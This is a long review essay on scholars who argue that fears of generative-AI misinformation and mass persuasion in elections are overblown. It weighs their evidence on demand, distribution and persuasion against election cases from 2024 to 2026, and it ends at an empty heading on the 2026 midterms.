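# Scholars who argue that fears of AI-driven misinformation and mass persuasion are overblown

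## The fears and the scholars who call them overblown

Some communication scholars, cognitive scientists and computer scientists argue that generative AI will change public opinion far less than many people fear. They say that people mostly accept what already suits them and have little attention to spare, and that reaching people costs much more than producing false content. Because false content was cheap to produce long before AI, they expect a further drop in its cost to matter little.

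Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Misinformation is outright false information, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. This narrow definition excludes a true report of one immigrant's crime that a politician uses to suggest that immigrants in general are dangerous. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as a slowed-down video or an old photograph with a false caption.

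The debate also borrows the terms supply and demand from economics. The supply of misinformation is how much of it exists, and the demand is how much people seek it out or welcome it. Distribution is how content reaches people, whether through followers, platform ranking, paid ads or news coverage. Exposure is the number of people who see it. Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect as the average change in attitude or behavior relative to a control group, usually in percentage points.

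### The worried view

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, sorted the fears into four: more misinformation, better misinformation, personalized misinformation, and plausible but unintended errors. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, turned to elections and added fears about new ways of getting information, a loss of shared reality, and relationships between people and AI systems. Both lists come from people who reject the fears, so each fear should be stated as the people who hold it would state it.

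The worry about quantity is that one person with a chatbot can write thousands of false posts for almost nothing. Enough of them could drown out accurate reporting or leave readers unsure what to believe, and could degrade public debate without changing any votes. Better fakes are harder to debunk and may slip past professionals. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 made-up stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

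Personalization extends microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to different people based on data about them. Campaigns once had to pay someone to write each version, and AI removes that expense. In *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of 21 experts, one AI researcher called personal, one-to-one persuasion by text a bigger threat to democracy than a fake video, since others can debunk the video. Fact-checkers can't do the same for a private conversation because they can't see it.

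The fear of accidental error involves no bad actor. A chatbot can state a falsehood as confidently as a fact to someone who asked in good faith. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set this fear aside in 2023 because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread. It has since grown into the fear about new ways of getting information. Search engines and social platforms now have AI built in, users often get one answer instead of a page of links, and news organizations may lose the readers who pay for reporting. Deceivers can exploit these AI tools too. On October 20, 2026, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council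 on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give such an operation credibility that no social media post could match.

The fear about shared reality is that people will reject true evidence as well as believe false evidence. Once anyone can fake a video, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay report, people who had seen a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after they learned that the clip was fake. Each participant saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether the doubt lasted. The danger may be greater in a war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes actual deepfakes, which promote belief in something false, from merely alleged ones, which lead people to reject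 what is true.

Another fear is that an AI companion that never tires and remembers its user might gain a friend's influence, which a company or a hostile government might then use. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned this possibility in a footnote and called it entirely speculative. Two years later, Simon and Altay gave it its own row in their table.

These fears are common among people with some claim to expertise. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. Its *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of over 1,300 leaders and experts, ranked the same risk second over two years, behind economic confrontation between states, and fourth over ten years. These rankings cover all misinformation and disinformation, whether or not AI is involved. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" only 30th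 over two years, though the World Economic Forum suggests that they may have counted some AI dangers under other headings, including misinformation.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 86% thought that AI's role in spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of its use to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Simon and Altay cite a survey of the general public in eight countries, in which 84% of respondents were concerned about fake content made with AI.

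*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. They placed false information among the five most severe of 24 AI risks and gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. But this item describes AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, the fear the skeptics have said least about. Deliberate disinformation was a separate item, which 22.1% of the experts named among their top three concerns. In a smaller survey, *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 78% of respondents rated election interference by deepfake video as a top urgent risk, but only 54 of the 454 people invited took part.

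Surveys of this kind measure worry, which is weak evidence about persuasion. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting and knowledge of non-technical matters. Simon and Altay go further, complaining that computer scientists dominate the public discussion even though building AI does not make anyone an authority on its effects on society.

### The skeptics

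Felix Simon, a communication scholar, was at the Oxford Internet Institute when the 2023 essay appeared. Sacha Altay, then at the University of Zurich, studies misinformation and trust in news. Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people are hard to fool because they check a claim against what they already know, weigh the arguments for it and consider who is making it. The three wrote the essay before AI had played much part in any election, so they relied on older research on media and persuasion. Simon and Altay revisited the question in 2025, after the elections of 2023 and 2024.

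The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University also think the fears are overblown. In 2023 they predicted that AI would bring no misinformation apocalypse, because it makes false content easier to produce but no easier to distribute. They checked the prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Other researchers have supplied much of the underlying evidence. Alberto Acerbi has worked with Altay and Mercier on how little misinformation most people consume. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed behavioral research in 2024 and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low and concentrated in a motivated fringe.

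In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They count both of those as transformative, so by "normal" they do not mean weak. In November 2026 they started a research organization, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out its outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society, and they call resilience the most neglected defense.

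They argue similarly that the obstacle for misinformation is getting people to see and believe it, rather than producing it. A more capable model would therefore refute their view only if its new capabilities removed that obstacle. Chatbots that hold conversations are the most likely to do so.

### Why the alarm keeps coming back

The skeptics' favorite explanation for the popularity of these fears is the third-person effect, people's tendency to believe that the media sway others more than themselves. W. Phillips Davison described the effect in 1983, and Altay and Acerbi later linked it to alarm about misinformation. The same pattern may hold for AI, since Americans in one study thought they would use ChatGPT more critically than other people would.

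If most people rate themselves harder to fool than everyone else, they may be overestimating themselves rather than underestimating others, so the effect alone doesn't show that fears of misinformation are overblown. Simon and Altay therefore also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at spotting false news, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. These findings are reassuring about gullibility but less so about shared reality, where undue doubt is itself the concern.

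A second explanation comes from the psychologist Amy Orben, who in 2020 described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology alarms the public, and politicians pass the question to researchers, who start almost from scratch each time. Before they have an answer, a newer technology has taken over the headlines. Simon and Altay see the alarm over AI and elections as another round of this cycle and list the incentives that sustain it. Technology companies gain when others believe their products are powerful, bold claims win more coverage and funding than careful ones, and politicians can look active by confronting a technology. They also grant that some of the alarm has better grounds, because large technical systems are easier to steer while they are new and many journalists and activists have watched governments use digital tools against them.

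Kapoor and Narayanan describe a history of similar warnings. In 1912, concern about photo retouching led to a bill in the US Congress that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, partly because of their alleged potential for misinformation. When Meta openly released its much stronger LLaMA model in 2023, news outlets reported fears of a deluge, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no large-scale voter persuasion that anyone had traced to it or to similar models. They suspect the alarm is oddly comforting because a technological problem seems to promise a technological fix. The warnings have continued even though earlier predictions were not borne out. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024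 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and renewed the warning for the 2026 midterms.

A list of failed warnings does not show that the next one will fail. GPT-2 could barely keep to a subject for a page, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a system that can argue with a voter for an hour. Some warnings may also have failed because people heeded them, a possibility that Simon and Altay accept. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show whether it is true. The history is mainly a reason to ask for evidence before accepting the latest prediction.

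### What the alarm costs, and what the skeptics concede

The skeptics think false alarms are themselves harmful. In *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon (2023) warned that excessive predictions could reduce trust in accurate news and crowd out other problems with AI. He was speaking two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit and did not want a moral panic to drive the regulation under discussion there. Simon and Altay add that broad laws against AI misinformation could restrict legitimate speech. Voters who constantly hear that AI is corrupting elections may also stop believing the results. The focus on AI also leaves officials and reporters less time for older threats, such as purges of voter rolls and the intimidation of election workers.

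The evidence for these harms is thin. In one study of the 2024 US election, people who followed more news about AI worried more about its role in election misinformation, but people who were already worried may read more of that news. Another study found that alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print. It is also somewhat awkward to argue both that media messages rarely influence people and that alarmist media messages damage democracy. Simon and Altay acknowledge this problem and say that the effects of alarmist messages will also be small compared with the long decline of trust in institutions. They also concede that overreacting to AI may, on average, do less harm than underreacting.

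The skeptics all count non-consensual sexual images among the real harms of generative AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan add child sexual abuse material. Simon and Altay note that fake nudes can humiliate women and drive them out of public life, which is a political harm even though the images persuade nobody of anything. Simon, Altay and Mercier also mention identity theft and scams. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that scams differ from political misinformation because a more convincing video may well help a scammer take more money from the victim. They also count the liar's dividend among the real dangers. Simon and Altay accept that risk but doubt that AI adds much to it, since politicians have always found excuses for denying embarrassing evidence.

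The evidence in the 2023 essay comes mostly from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive news media, and Simon, Altay and Mercier say they cannot rule out a larger negative effect in other countries.

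## Why more and better false content may change few minds

Before a false story can affect an election, someone has to make it and get people to see it. Those people must then pay attention to it, believe it and act differently because of it. Generative AI makes false stories far easier to make, but the skeptics argue that it helps much less with the later steps, where most false stories already fail.

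A rough formula makes the argument easier to check:

> Minds changed = people exposed × persuasive effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a propagandist publishes 1,000 false posts that reach 200,000 people and persuade 0.5% of them, or 1,000 people. If a fifth of those 1,000 still hold the new view on election day, the posts have changed 200 minds. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen when AI multiplies the number of posts by 100.

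| Scenario | False posts | People exposed | Effect (percentage points) | Share that lasts | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 200 |
| More posts, same audience | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 200 |
| More posts, audience 10% larger | 100,000 | 220,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 220 |
| More posts, twice as persuasive | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 20% | 400 |
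| More posts, audience ten times larger | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 2,000 |

The number of posts does not appear in the formula, so extra posts matter only if they reach more people or if seeing more of them makes people easier to persuade. People who worry about large amounts of false content expect something like the last row, while the skeptics expect the second or third.

### Supply and demand

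*Misinformation reloaded* argues that false stories are already plentiful and free, that many of them go unnoticed, and that people who want one can easily find it. If so, producing more would probably not enlarge the audience. The 2021 shutdown of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, suggests how much demand matters. After Parler went offline following the attack on the US Capitol, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because the audience moved to similar sites, according to Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*.

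Most people seem to want little false content. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) combined data on Americans' television, desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, including 54 minutes on television news and about 10 on online news. Sites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan took up 0.15% of total media time, or roughly 40 seconds a day.

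Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records and estimated what appeared in their feeds. Fake news sources supplied 5% of the political links in those feeds, but 1% of the users accounted for 80% of that exposure. Excluding the most extreme accounts, fake news sources supplied an average of 1.18% of the political links in a user's feed. The researchers estimated that these remaining users saw an average of about ten fake news links in the last month of the campaign, assuming people saw one in twenty of the posts in their feeds.

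Large view counts can make false content seem more prevalent than it is. Budak and colleagues note that posts by Russian trolls may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but those posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

These figures come from studies that mostly classify whole websites, so they miss a false claim that a politician makes on an ordinary news program, as well as memes, group chats and posts without a link. Jon Roozenbeek, a misinformation researcher at King's College London, says in an article carried by the Pulitzer Center that anyone who defines misinformation as fabricated news won't see much of it. The data also predate generative AI. The Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic content as prevalent across most social media sites, with much of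 it designed to grab attention or rank high in search. The small audience for fake news websites before 2020 is therefore only indirect evidence about AI-made videos in a feed today.

Averages can also hide small groups that do real harm. Allen and colleagues found that 0.7% of their desktop panel read fake news for at least a minute a day and read more of it than mainstream news. The same share of all American adults would be well over a million people. Budak and colleagues point to evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and they want platforms to be held accountable for what the heaviest consumers see. Such harm is a good reason to worry about misinformation, but a weaker reason to worry about AI in particular. The typical heavy consumer in the Twitter study already had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, against 49 for the typical user, so another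 thousand false articles would add little.

Demand for false stories may be less fixed than the argument assumes. Years of exposure to them could create the distrust that sends people looking for more, and studies of who visits dubious sites cover people only after their tastes have formed. The best evidence against this possibility is an experiment that Budak and colleagues describe, in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in order of time instead of the platform's usual ranking. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, yet after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. But three months is a short time to form or lose a worldview, and Budak and colleagues think the total effect of social media on society is probably impossible to measure.

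Other researchers interpret the evidence on misinformation differently. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) cite several studies as signs that misinformation can harm individuals and societies, for example by changing health behavior. Scientific American reported on a *Nature* commentary that called online misinformation an even bigger threat to democracy than people think.

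### Better fakes and the 20-to-100 calculation

AI could also make false content more convincing. The skeptics reply that propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and still often use crude fakes, because these serve their purpose. People also judge a video by its source. Simon and Altay write that a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. They concede that propagandists may abandon crude fakes now that convincing ones take only minutes to make, and they leave open whether the better fakes will persuade more people.

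*Misinformation reloaded* also argues that AI might make reliable news more appealing, as well as misinformation. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. These numbers depend on the assumptions of a model the essay cites from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022).

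The model scores the news that people see. It takes the percentage of all items that are reliable and that people accept, and subtracts the percentage that are misinformation and that people accept. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assume that misinformation makes up 5% of the news people see, and that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation. The score is then:

> (0.95 × 60) − (0.05 × 30) = 57 − 1.5 = 55.5

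If misinformation is 5% of the news, the score rises by 0.95 when people accept one percentage point more of the reliable news and falls by 0.05 when they accept one point more of the misinformation. Acceptance of misinformation must rise by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 points to cancel a one-point gain for reliable news. If misinformation is only 1% of the news, as some studies found in Germany, it must rise by 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 points.

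The ratio depends only on how common misinformation is, which helps the argument because the acceptance rates are uncertain. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier explain in an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, that most estimates of these rates come from experiments with hand-picked and sometimes old stories. One study that used popular new stories found that people accepted 57% of the true ones and 37% of the false ones.

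But the ratio compares two gains, and reliable news may not gain anything. In that case, any rise in the appeal of misinformation would make matters worse. Simon and Altay now assume that cheaper high-quality content will help producers of misinformation more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect.

The skeptics can still reply that the loss would be small, since the score would fall only from 55.5 to 52 if people accepted every piece of misinformation they saw. That small drop is also a reason to distrust the score, because a public that believed every false story it saw would seem almost as well informed as before. The model gives a football result the same weight as a false report that a polling place has closed. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that it leaves out extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. They answer that a true report could counter each one and would then be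 as valuable as the falsehood is harmful, but this holds only if the true report reaches the people who saw the false one.

The basic model also keeps the share of misinformation fixed. In an extended version, items that people accept become more common, as they might through sharing or platform ranking. Misinformation comes to dominate only when this feedback is about 100 times stronger for it than for reliable news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier call that difference highly unrealistic, but the result again depends on misinformation starting out rare.

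### Personal messages and the cost of reaching people

Personalized persuasion requires both tailored content and a way to reach the right person. There is little evidence that tailoring the content of ads makes them much more effective. Simon and Altay report that GPT-4 wrote persuasive political messages in one experiment, but that messages tailored to the reader were not statistically more persuasive than generic ones. Another study found diminishing returns from targeting people on more than a few key attributes. Studies that find large benefits often ask people how persuasive a message seems, and people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. Studies that measure attitudes afterward find much smaller effects.

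Campaigns also need accurate, current data about each voter, which many do not have. AI may help, since models can guess a person's location or occupation from their public posts. But voters tend to dislike messages that seem too closely tailored to them, and these can backfire when they come from a party the voter doesn't support. Campaigns spend most of their targeting money on ads that target a single trait, such as gender.

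Reaching voters still takes money or effort. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated the importance of distribution with an AI-made image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a legitimate news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

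The example also shows that distribution can take little effort. The hoaxer got a check mark easily because Twitter had weakened its verification system, and other people then spread the image. Budak and colleagues note that politicians and journalists often carry viral falsehoods to far bigger audiences than the original posts reached. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that on platforms such as TikTok, the content of a video matters, not who posted it, and that some synthetic videos had tens of millions of views by 2023. If software recommends content from unknown accounts, a propagandist can try thousands of videos and wait for one to catch on. More supply would then bring that propagandist more exposure, although the video would have to displace something else because viewers' time is limited.

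AI can also run the accounts that distribute false content. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square* (2019) reports a simulation of attacks on a social network. Flooding the network with appealing but low-quality content did damage, but getting real users to follow fake accounts did the most. An AI system that kept up thousands of believable personas for months might win such followers at little cost. This is a more serious challenge to the skeptics than the volume of content, because it would directly enlarge the audience. But the simulation does not show how easily AI accounts could win followers.

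### How hard people are to persuade

Even messages that reach their audience usually change little. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly decide who receives real campaign messages. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who analyzed 40 earlier field experiments and ran nine of their own. On average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. The nine new experiments tested personal contact with voters, so they provide less evidence about ads. The finding also applies only to general elections, where most voters already know the parties. People may be easier to mislead about a subject they know nothing about.

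In a study published in 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues tested online ads on a much larger scale. Over eight months, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each, roughly three a day. Even at that volume, the ads produced only small differences in turnout, which were distinguishable from zero but much smaller than commentators tend to assume. Small effects can still matter in a close race, since a shift of a tenth of a percentage point among 1.7 million people would be 1,700 votes.

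In a study published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues instead removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They found no effect on political knowledge, polarization, views of the candidates, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy. Because both sides' ads were removed, their effects on views of the candidates could have canceled out. That explains the result for political knowledge less well, because ads from both sides might have been expected to increase it.

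These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, and a shocking fake might work differently. In research closer to misinformation, Budak and colleagues report that exposure to the Russian influence campaign of 2016 was not associated with changes in voters' attitudes or behavior. Simon and Altay add that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly affect how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. If removing a false belief barely affects a vote, creating one may not have much effect either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a lie may leave an impression that a correction does not erase.

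Repetition might get around these limits. In psychology experiments, people become more likely to believe a claim when they hear it again, a pattern known as the illusory truth effect. A propagandist with unlimited content could repeat a claim in thousands of wordings. Simon and Altay answer that the effect disappears when people distrust the source. Repeating false statements by Donald Trump increased belief in them among Republicans but decreased it among Democrats. The 754 ads are also evidence against a large effect of repetition, at least on voting. Repetition could still strengthen beliefs among people who already trust the source, and Budak and colleagues say that harms are more likely to build up in the small groups with frequent and intense exposure. For most other people, effects on beliefs and attitudes fade quickly.

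### Outside the rich democracies

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025) warns against drawing global conclusions from online studies in a few wealthy nations. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms do less to protect users there and some countries lack reliable news outlets. Of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content in 2020, only 13% went to content from outside the United States.

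Misinformation can have severe consequences. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* mentions Myanmar, where false information on Facebook may have contributed to genocide against the Rohingya minority. The study found similar psychological factors at work in different regions. This suggests that people in poorer countries are no more gullible than anyone else, and that any greater harm comes from what they see and the conditions they live in.

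The skeptics' argument about supply may also be weaker in such places. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that AI may help propagandists sound more natural to people in other countries. Convincing false content may have been scarce in languages with few news outlets and few moderators, and AI could make it plentiful.

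In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI mostly to reinforce people's existing habits. They think most people will continue to read little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They expect the greatest political effects in two other areas. AI makes it easier for actors with limited capacity to monitor people and produce content, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into the systems themselves. Such a government would have less need to push propaganda into people's feeds, because people would bring their own questions to the system.

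## What AI-made content did in the elections of 2024 to 2026

About half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2024, the first big election year in which almost anyone could make a convincing fake. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared their optimistic 2023 prediction with what people had done with AI.

### The 78 cases

Kapoor and Narayanan drew their evidence from the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections around the world. For each of its 78 cases, they judged whether someone had intended to deceive. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a speech that a candidate openly translated with AI, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question.

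They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 other deceptive cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently wanted better campaign material and did not intend to mislead anyone. A few uses arguably helped voters. Journalists in Venezuela presented critical news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation, and a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read aloud.

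This coding captures intent, not harm. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the case falls in the non-deceptive half, even though the voter may lose the chance to vote.

For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make similar content. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED's database listed as AI-generated turned out to feature a hired actor.

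The best-known case was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote. The call played a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. Existing rules covered such calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. The trick also depended on people believing that the president would phone them with such a request. The call's effect on turnout is unknown.

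In another widely reported case, Donald Trump shared a post implying that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. It included AI-made pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, along with two real pictures of a Trump supporter who likes Swift's music. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the campaign could have handed out free T-shirts at a rally and photographed people wearing them, or added an endorsement to any existing photo of Swift. Trump also needed no help distributing the post, because it came from his own account.

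Many people made cheap fakes that year. In one video, actors accused Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, of a hit-and-run, and another video slowed her speech so that she seemed to slur. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

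Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion about the elections of 2023 and 2024, arguing that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI. They also point out how much campaigning any fake had to compete with. Spending on the 2024 US elections exceeded $15 billion, and online ads for the presidential race cost $1.35 billion on Google and Meta alone.

### What a list of known cases misses

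A case enters a database only if someone notices it, recognizes it as AI and reports it, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the low total could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that many entries are missing. They are somewhat reassured by a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which has 133 entries and starts in September 2023. But both lists depend on public reports, so they are likely to miss the same cases. Text is probably the largest gap, since an AI-written post looks like any other post.

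The cheap fake ratios may also undercount AI images, because fact-checkers can often trace a recycled photograph to its original, but a new AI image has no original to find. The ratios also count items rather than viewers, so a deepfake with ten million views counts the same as a cheap fake that nobody watched.

Cost per item is a fair measure for a single robocall but not for a large campaign. At $300 each, 1,000 different videos would cost $300,000 without AI. AI also saves time, which matters if a propagandist wants to publish a fake the night before a vote, and it removes the need for an impersonator, who might refuse the job or talk to the police. The skeptics can answer that 1,000 videos are no more effective than one if they reach the same small audience. But that answer depends on the argument about demand and distribution, so the cost estimates do not independently support the skeptics'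 case.

The study also did not measure how many people saw each item or changed their minds because of it. It based its conclusion that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared on the absence of visible damage. Fakes that overturned elections would have been hard to miss, so this is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weak evidence against a shift of half a percentage point, which nobody would have noticed without an experiment.

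It also does not explain why deceptive deepfakes were rare. According to PolitiFact, sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and many of these laws required labels on synthetic media close to a vote. The laws may have deterred some people from making deepfakes.

### Law, reputation and plausibility

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, treat fear of this kind as central. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including influencers, consultants and advertisers.

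Interviewees in both places had expected many deceptive deepfakes but mostly saw other things. Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flatters the politician** | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorized, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
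| **Attacks the politician** | "Deep roasts", such as a film scene with opponents' faces swapped in | Deceptive deepfakes, such as a speech altered to add controversial statements |

Indian creators often deliberately made it obvious that their content was AI-generated. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, gave an image a cartoonish look so that viewers would know it was artificial, and said it still delivered its message. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, put a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Creators feared defamation charges, and an influencer caught lying could lose an account that had taken years to build. In Taiwan, people who share deepfakes of candidates can go to prison.

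A fake also has to fit what people already find believable, which is close to the skeptics' argument about demand. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, could tell that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real statement of that kind would have caused an international outcry.

Daepp and colleagues present law, reputation and social context as an alternative to the skeptics' emphasis on quality, cost and distribution. The two accounts overlap, since Simon and Altay also argue that reputation restrains news outlets, which would be ruined if they were caught using AI to mislead. But the accounts have different implications for a campaign with a large advertising budget. Such a campaign can easily pay for distribution, so if it avoids deepfakes, it more likely does so because it fears the consequences. That restraint could disappear if the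 law went unenforced or voters stopped objecting.

The interviewees may have given more flattering reasons for their behavior than the true ones, and creators willing to talk to researchers are probably more careful than average. The interviews also cannot show whether any of this content persuaded voters. They do show a gap in the 78-case study, which sets non-deceptive uses aside. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with likable AI-generated cartoon avatars and became president. The avatars deceived nobody but may still have won votes, although Kapoor and Narayanan note that a campaign could have drawn them cheaply without AI.

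### Propagandists with nothing to lose

Legal and reputational risks do little to restrain foreign governments, or troll groups and content farms that can discard one account and open another. Daepp and colleagues found that these operators gained more from AI's efficiency than from its realism. They could use AI to reword one message hundreds of times so that it no longer looked like spam, a practice the researchers call "AIPasta". An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same caption. In an experiment that Daepp and colleagues cite, people were also more likely to see a real public consensus in reworded posts than in identical ones.

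For years, propaganda accounts in Taiwan gave themselves away by clumsily converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters into the traditional ones used locally. AI now helps them avoid that mistake. After a mistranslated government alert reported a missile instead of a satellite, posts varied by AI quickly appeared online. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such bursts to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with traffic. The aim was to crowd out other discussion, which does not require anyone to believe a particular lie.

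A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Morgan Wack and colleagues followed a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the propagandists gained output without losing persuasiveness. But the people in the experiment might never have visited the site on their own, so the result doesn't establish that the site's influence grew.

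OpenAI described two later operations in October 2026, after banning the accounts involved. Russian operators set up a sham research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A few of the operation's claims became prominent enough that officials publicly denied them. The Iranian operation with seven invented reporters got its articles into real outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

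In both operations, the content that spread had help from a real institution or an existing outlet. That fits the skeptics' view that distribution is the hard part. The operations also show how AI can help with distribution, since an editor is more likely to accept an article from a reporter who seems real. An official denial shows that a claim reached officials, but not that the public believed it. OpenAI can describe only operations that use its products and that it detects.

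### The 2026 midterms

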